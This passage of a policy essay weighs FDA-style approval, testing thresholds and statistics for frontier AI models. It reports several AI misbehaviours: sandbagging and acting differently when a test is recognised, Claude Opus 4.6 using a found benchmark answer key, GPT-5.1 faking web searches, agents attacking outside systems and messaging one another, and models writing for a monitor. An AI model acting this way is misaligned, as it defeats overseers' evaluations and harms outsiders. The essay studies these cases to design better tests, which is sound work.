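Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Large developers would have to test their models, and outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review them. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model could foreseeably and soon cause over $1 billion in losses or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. None of the incidents disclosed so far caused harm on that scale. The government would have to prove that a model was dangerous, whereas a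 drug company has to satisfy the FDA that its product is safe. The draft would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, so it could remove existing duties as well as add new ones.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has also published a framework that includes a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Both parties have backed compulsory rules for frontier models, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Lau, Frame and colleagues think the states may move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

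### Advice with no approval decision behind it

CAISI or AISI could publish a recommended test at any time, but it would be no more legally binding than the FDA's 2008 guidance on diabetes drugs. Diabetes companies followed that guidance because they needed the FDA's approval, and AI developers don't need approval from anyone. Their position is closer to that of the pesticide maker that had already registered its product and could refuse the regulator.

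Advice can still have some effect. Five developers let CAISI test their models though no law required it, probably because cooperating required little of them and was good for their reputations. Cooperation would be harder to get for a test that was expensive, delayed a release or was likely to produce an embarrassing result. The Associated Press points out that AI companies can limit the access of the independent evaluators they hire, and can stop using them altogether.

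Parrillo's explanation of why companies obey the FDA would only partly apply to the American AI Security Act. A developer would have a great deal at stake and might not know in advance what the NSA would recommend. But repeating a month's evaluation costs much less than repeating a phase 3 trial, and the agency couldn't gain influence by delaying, because the developer could release the model after the deadline. The FDA's 30-day review of plans for human trials works similarly. That review would also be a better template for preventing another incident like July's, because it happens before the experiment starts. No public body had to approve OpenAI's test before it ran.

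The US government may already be able to delay a model through export licensing. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. The claim comes from a minor news site and needs better confirmation. Even if it is accurate, export licensing is a poor substitute for deciding whether a developer has tested a model properly, because it controls who can receive the model abroad.

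### Contracts, insurance and lawsuits

Governments could use their own spending instead. Since 2011 the US government has had a common security assessment, FedRAMP, for the cloud services its agencies use. It could similarly require a named test for the AI models they use, without regulating every sale. Gottheimer has proposed a cruder use of the same power, a ban on Chinese open-weight models on government devices. A developer that refused a required test would lose only one large customer, while a drug company that fails to satisfy the FDA loses the whole American market. Contract terms would also miss developers that don't sell to governments, and would cover research models only if the government extended the terms to a supplier's internal work.

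Insurers could ask for a test before covering a developer and use the result to set the premium. A developer that wanted cover would have a reason to cooperate. This works best when insurers have many past claims to learn from, but so far there have been few AI incidents and none with enormous damages. The richest developers, which train the most capable models, could also do without insurance.

Lawsuits could put pressure on developers even without a regulator. In October a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. An Australian government review has suggested a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm. Under either proposal, a company that had skipped a respected public test would find it harder to claim it had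 been careful.

But courts act after someone has been harmed, and only if someone brings a case. Zhang points out that Hugging Face did not publicly pursue OpenAI over the break-in and instead worked with it to repair the damage. Two of the three organisations whose systems Claude entered had not noticed until Anthropic told them. Lawsuits might reinforce a test that a public body had already chosen, but they are unlikely to lead to one.

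## What a required test for a class of AI models would have to specify

If one of these bodies gained the power to require a test, it would have to decide which models to cover, what to measure, how good a result must be and how quickly the rules could change. The FDA made the same choices for heart rhythm and diabetes drugs, and some of its choices suit AI better than others.

### Computing power, ability or use

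The EU sets its threshold at 10²⁵ training operations and California sets its at 10²⁶. A developer knows how many operations it used before anyone tests the model, so there is little room for argument about whether the rules apply. But the number of operations doesn't measure how the model behaves, and the threshold goes out of date quickly. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice assumed that its strictest rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement accompanying Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the code's safety rules, they warned that hundreds of models might cross the EU's threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold, let developers contest it quickly, or consider measures of ability.

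Defining the class by ability would fit the hazard better, since a model that cannot hack cannot break into anyone's servers. But a regulator would have to test a model to find out whether it belonged to the class. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how a model might deliberately do badly on such a test if it recognised that showing a dangerous ability could lead to retraining or withdrawal. That model would be wrongly left out of the class.

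The third possibility is to decide which models to test by how they are used. The agents in the 2026 incidents did their damage by using software tools over many steps. Regulators required QT studies of nearly every drug that reaches the bloodstream, because drugs reach the heart through the blood. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to test every frontier model that can act on other computers, though this is only an inference from the drug case.

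Anyone can add tools to a model later. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that further training or new software around a model can change its risks, so it is unclear when a modified model counts as a new one. Drug regulators rarely have this problem, because a molecule stays the same whoever sells it. A regulator could use the computing threshold to decide who must register a model, and the model's abilities and access to tools to decide who must run the test.

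### Models that resemble a tested one

The EU code already lets a developer skip the independent outside evaluation for a risk if the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise and know of no difference that would materially increase it.

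This is sensible for minor updates, but the conditions have two gaps. First, the reference model need not have passed any test under the code. A model on the market before the code was published in July 2025 can also qualify, if nothing else suggests an unacceptable risk. Second, the benchmarks measure what a model can do, while the 2026 incidents also raised the question of what it tends to do. The third condition covers only known tendencies, and a developer that has never looked for a tendency won't know about it.

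Similar drugs were not always equally safe. Fexofenadine is safe, although the body makes it from terfenadine. Models from one developer can differ too, as Anthropic's did in Irregular's faulty test environment. A body that adopted the EU's exemption could check for such differences by adding a short test of the tendency itself to the quick benchmarks.

### Whether a model behaves in a test as it does in use

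An AI model may recognise a test and behave differently, whereas a volunteer's potassium channels respond to a drug the same way whether or not anyone is measuring them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between results in pre-release tests and behaviour in the real world. Developers who sign the EU code promise tests with "external validity", meaning that the results indicate how a model behaves outside the test.

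Ordinary tests are easy to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It classified 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, and 5.38% of the real conversations as tests. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. This shows that the model can tell the difference when asked, but not that it thinks about the difference while it works. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2 mentioned unprompted that it might be being tested in 1.2 to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

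Recognising a test can also change a model's behaviour. In experiments that a speaker from Apollo Research described in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a model took more covert actions when researchers removed the passages of its written reasoning that mentioned a test, and fewer when they inserted such passages. The effect was partial, and the speaker could not fully explain why.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the gap as a subtraction:

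differential = rate of the behaviour in tests − rate in use

In one example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the regulator's limit for real use is 10%. If the model schemes 20 percentage points less often in tests than in real use (a differential of −20 points), its real rate is 25%, well over the limit it seemed to meet. The 20-point figure is invented, but the argument does not depend on it. More runs of the same test would only measure the 5% more precisely, so the body requiring the test would have to compare behaviour in settings that look like tests with behaviour in settings that look like ordinary use.

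In some of the 2026 incidents, the bias may have been in the opposite direction. A model that believes nobody can be hurt, as Mythos 5 apparently did, may attack more freely than it would in ordinary work, so a test could overstate the danger. This inference from how the incidents unfolded suggests that a required test should vary what the model is told about its situation.

More realistic environments make tests harder for models to recognize, but only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment that imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On ordinary coding tasks, the models could barely tell it from real use. The best was right 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But when the tasks gave a model a chance to sabotage safety research, the models still found the transcripts more test-like than real ones.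 The abstract of *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also attributes recognition to the plausibility of the task rather than the realism of the surroundings. A test of whether an agent will attack outsiders has to give it the chance to do so, and that alone may let the agent recognize the test.

Testers can't solve the problem by discarding runs in which the model mentions a test, because a model can respond to signs of testing without mentioning them. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to write code slightly differently in test-like settings. When they suppressed every detected mention of testing in one model's reasoning, the difference in its code persisted. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers looked inside a model and found signs that it recognised a test in about 26%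 of problems on a standard coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations. A post on the forum LessWrong, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic accidentally trained Mythos and Opus 4.7 on their written reasoning, which may have taught them to write what a monitor would like to see.

Researchers do not agree on what test recognition is. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, found that it rises steadily with model size across 15 models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several ways of measuring it and found that only one of the 15 correlations between them was statistically significant. A rule that told developers to "control for test recognition" would therefore mean little unless it specified how to measure it.

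### Testing on real conversations

Williams and colleagues propose a method that avoids much of this. They take the beginnings of real conversations with an older model, have the new model write the next reply, and count the bad replies. GPT-5.2 identified these transcripts as tests about as rarely as it did real conversations. Where the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction 92% of the time, though its estimates of the rates were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. A set of deliberately difficult prompts predicted the direction 54% of the time on the same categories.

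The method has weaknesses as a regulatory test. Overall, it predicted GPT-5.4's rates no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. It needs a developer's private records, and the average error rose to a factor of 2.44 when the researchers used a public collection of conversations instead. It works best for chat, where a reply changes nothing in the outside world. For agents, a second model has to invent the results of each action. When that model had enough background material, an automated judge could tell its results from real ones only about half the time, no better than chance. But that test used agents doing office coding work at OpenAI, not agents trying to break into anything.

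### A model known to fail

A thorough QT study includes moxifloxacin because a study that misses its known effect can't rule out the same effect in another drug. Few AI safety tests have an equivalent. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of four models, but they conceded that they might not have caught a model inclined to sabotage. Their automatic grader flagged some runs, but every one that people reviewed was a false alarm. Without a confirmed case, the researchers had trouble tuning the grader.

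A control could come from three places:

1. Researchers could train a model to misbehave, as Montoya and colleagues did with coding style. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists such "model organisms" among its examples of testing methods. Testers could set the strength of the fault, but a fault that somebody put there may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.
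2. Testers could reuse a failure that users have already met. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues showed that their method would have caught this before release.
3. OpenAI could rerun the model behind the Hugging Face attack, or Anthropic could supply Mythos 5, in a properly sealed environment.

The test would have to estimate roughly how often the control problem occurs, not just detect it once. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of the calculator trick per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They attribute the gap mainly to differences between their test system and the real one. QT regulators anticipated this problem by asking that the control's measured effect be roughly its usual size.

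The control's failure rate should also be close to the limit. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs in AISI's test, so even a crude test would detect the problem. If the limit were 1%, a control that failed 1% of the time would be much more informative. Testers would need about 300 runs of that control for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

### How many clean runs are enough

Ten of AISI's 122 runs (8.2%) contained an unsanctioned action, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15% if the runs were independent. Because this rate averages seven models, it would be a poor basis for judging any one product. Mythos 5 alone had nine such runs in 43 (21%), with an interval of roughly 10% to 36%.

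A model with no failures passes or fails by the 3/n rule. The last column applies each limit to a million tasks in real use:

| Runs without a failure | Largest failure rate still compatible | Failures per million tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Test runs are much easier to obtain than patients. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs when it reviewed its own tests, while each adult asthma trial needed 11,700 people. A body could therefore set a stricter limit than the FDA could and still allow occasional failures, which is fairer to good models. For example, if a company had to show with 95% confidence that its model's failure rate was below 1%, the model could not fail at all in 300 runs but could fail up to 20 times in 3,000.

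| True failure rate | Chance of passing with 300 runs | Chance of passing with 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | Almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 92% |
| 1% | 5% | 3% |

The larger test gives a model at half the limit a much better chance of passing, but doesn't improve the chance for a model at the limit. As with the QT study, the company bears the burden of an imprecise test.

The small test is also easy to cheat. A company whose model fails 0.5% of the time could run it five times and have a 72% chance of getting at least one clean result to submit. Drug companies find it hard to repeat a trial in secret because patients, hospitals and regulators know about it. AI developers would have to register each test before running it and report every result.

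A body also should not assume that all runs are independent, since agents in AISI's test influenced later runs. If 300 runs fall into groups of ten that influence one another, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, a standard correction divides the 300 by 2.8. This leaves the company with the equivalent of 107 independent runs and raises its limit from 1% to nearly 3%.

The EU code lets each signatory set its own criteria for acceptable risk. The company adds a safety margin and goes ahead only if the model meets the criteria with that margin. The margin should reflect the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", among other things, and the work at OpenAI provides some evidence of that accuracy. With an error as large as the one for the calculator trick, a model that tested at 0.1% would fail 2.1% of the time in use. The FDA applied the same 1.8 limit to every diabetes drug company,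 and results from AI developers would be hard to compare if each company chose its own limit.

### What the number leaves out

A bound on the failure rate holds only for the tasks in the test. Impossible tasks were an important factor in OpenAI's July incident, and a company that quietly removed them from its test would probably get a much lower rate. But the test would no longer measure how the model behaves when given an impossible task, which users will certainly give to agents.

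It also holds only for one set of safeguards, since OpenAI's models behaved far better with the instructions and software that its customers use. A limit based on the model without these safeguards may be needlessly strict for the public version, while one that covers only the public version does not protect anyone from the next internal test. A body setting the requirement would have to name both versions and probably set a limit for each.

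Many agents acting together are the hardest case. If 1,200 agents, roughly the number in the July incident, each had an independent 0.1% chance of going out of bounds, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one would. In July the agents did not act independently, and more than half of them joined the attack. Testing agents one at a time would miss this group behavior, just as the early diabetes trials missed heart attacks because they excluded patients with heart disease.

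Finally, counting failures gives a guessed password the same weight as an attempt to plant malicious code in a public project. Drug researchers had a similar problem with the test for potassium channel blocking, which flags both verapamil and cisapride although only cisapride appears to cause torsade. A body could count severe actions separately, but it would need more runs because they would be rarer.

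### A two-year guideline and a two-month model

The international group that wrote the heart-rhythm guideline took about two years, which was fast for such a guideline. Williams and colleagues studied four GPT-5 models that OpenAI released between August 2025 and March 2026, about one every two months. At that pace, OpenAI would release a dozen models while regulators wrote one guideline. The asthma trials took more than six years from the FDA's order to the last result. AI models tested on that schedule would be obsolete long before the trials ended.

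The test itself need not be slow, but the rules take longer to update. Signatories of the EU code accept that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The experts who led the drafting suggested revising the code at regular intervals, such as every two years, with emergency changes only in rare cases and continuous guidance from the AI Office in between.

That division could work if the slow document fixed the hazard, the class and the limit, and the fast one set the tasks. The FDA did something similar when it kept the 10-millisecond limit and changed the methods through published answers to questions. But AI testers also have to change their tasks because a model may recognize a test and find the answers. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it, according to Vishwarupe and colleagues.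 Regulators can publish every detail of a QT study without helping a drug pass it. An AI testing body would have to publish its method and limit but keep the tasks secret and replace them often.

The AI Office is also considering an approach with no fixed test. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (November 2026) invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who would have employee-like access to a developer's unreleased models, records and staff for an extended period. Such evaluators might have noticed in late May that OpenAI's agents were leaving one another messages. Findings from different companies would be hard to compare, so embedded evaluators seem better suited to finding a new signal than to measuring a known one.

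### Whether AI should have drug-style approval

Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto. The regulator demands evidence and uses it to decide whether the company can take the next step. They argue that each part strengthens the other. Companies test more, and follow the regulator's methods more closely, because they need its consent now and will need it again for their next product.

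Supporters of approval for AI mostly rely on the incentive it gives companies to comply. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug companies comply because they can't otherwise reach the market, while rich technology companies treat fines as a cost of doing business. Anderljung and colleagues, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA*, point out that governments already license air travel, power generation and banking. Stein and Dunlop proposed approval for AI in a 2023 report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Carpenter and Ezell cite that report for the view that catastrophic risks may justify strict rules from the start. *Certified Safe* (2024) recommends approval in stages, with some preparations starting before a regulator applies it to frontier models.

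Carpenter and Ezell doubted in 2024 that the conditions for approval regulation of frontier AI existed. A drug regulator knows what the product is and who makes it, can see that a trial is taking place, and has long experience of measuring harms such as liver damage. With frontier AI, outsiders may not know that a model exists, and some possible harms have never happened. Carpenter and Ezell thought the two greatest obstacles were enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk.

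Events since then have weakened the second obstacle a little. Testers can now count how often an agent acts against outsiders, which nobody had a pressing reason to do in 2024. But no one has shown that this rate predicts a catastrophe, so it would be a surrogate measure with much less evidence behind it than the QT interval had. Enforcement looks easier for the few companies that can afford the largest training runs, but no easier for research models that companies use only internally.

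The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes pre-approval, expects it to bring political favouritism, industry capture of the regulator and legal uncertainty. But it thinks the informal American system may already be worse. By its account, the White House used export controls against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic had to shut them down for weeks. This broadly matches the thinly sourced report that the Commerce Department had demanded export licences. The public never learned what made the models too dangerous or what later made them safe enough. Cato wants Congress to replace the informal system with one that has clear limits and oversight.

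A published test with a published pass mark would meet part of that complaint, since a developer would know in advance what it had to show. It would not prevent favouritism in granting exemptions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) describes a further risk, that a government acting too early will entrench a policy that does not work. The FDA wrote its diabetes rule in under six months and took more than eleven years to withdraw it, although companies had by then shown that the drugs were safe. An expiry date in the rule would reduce this risk, because the responsible body would have to justify keeping the test.

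A body could start by requiring a test, without the power to block a model's release. American drug regulation began partly that way. The 1906 law let the government remove bad drugs from sale but not keep them off the market in the first place, and advance review came only in the 1930s. However, Carpenter and Ezell think a regulator's power to set tests depends heavily on its power to refuse the product. They cite a study of 85 follow-up commitments for drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of those commitments.
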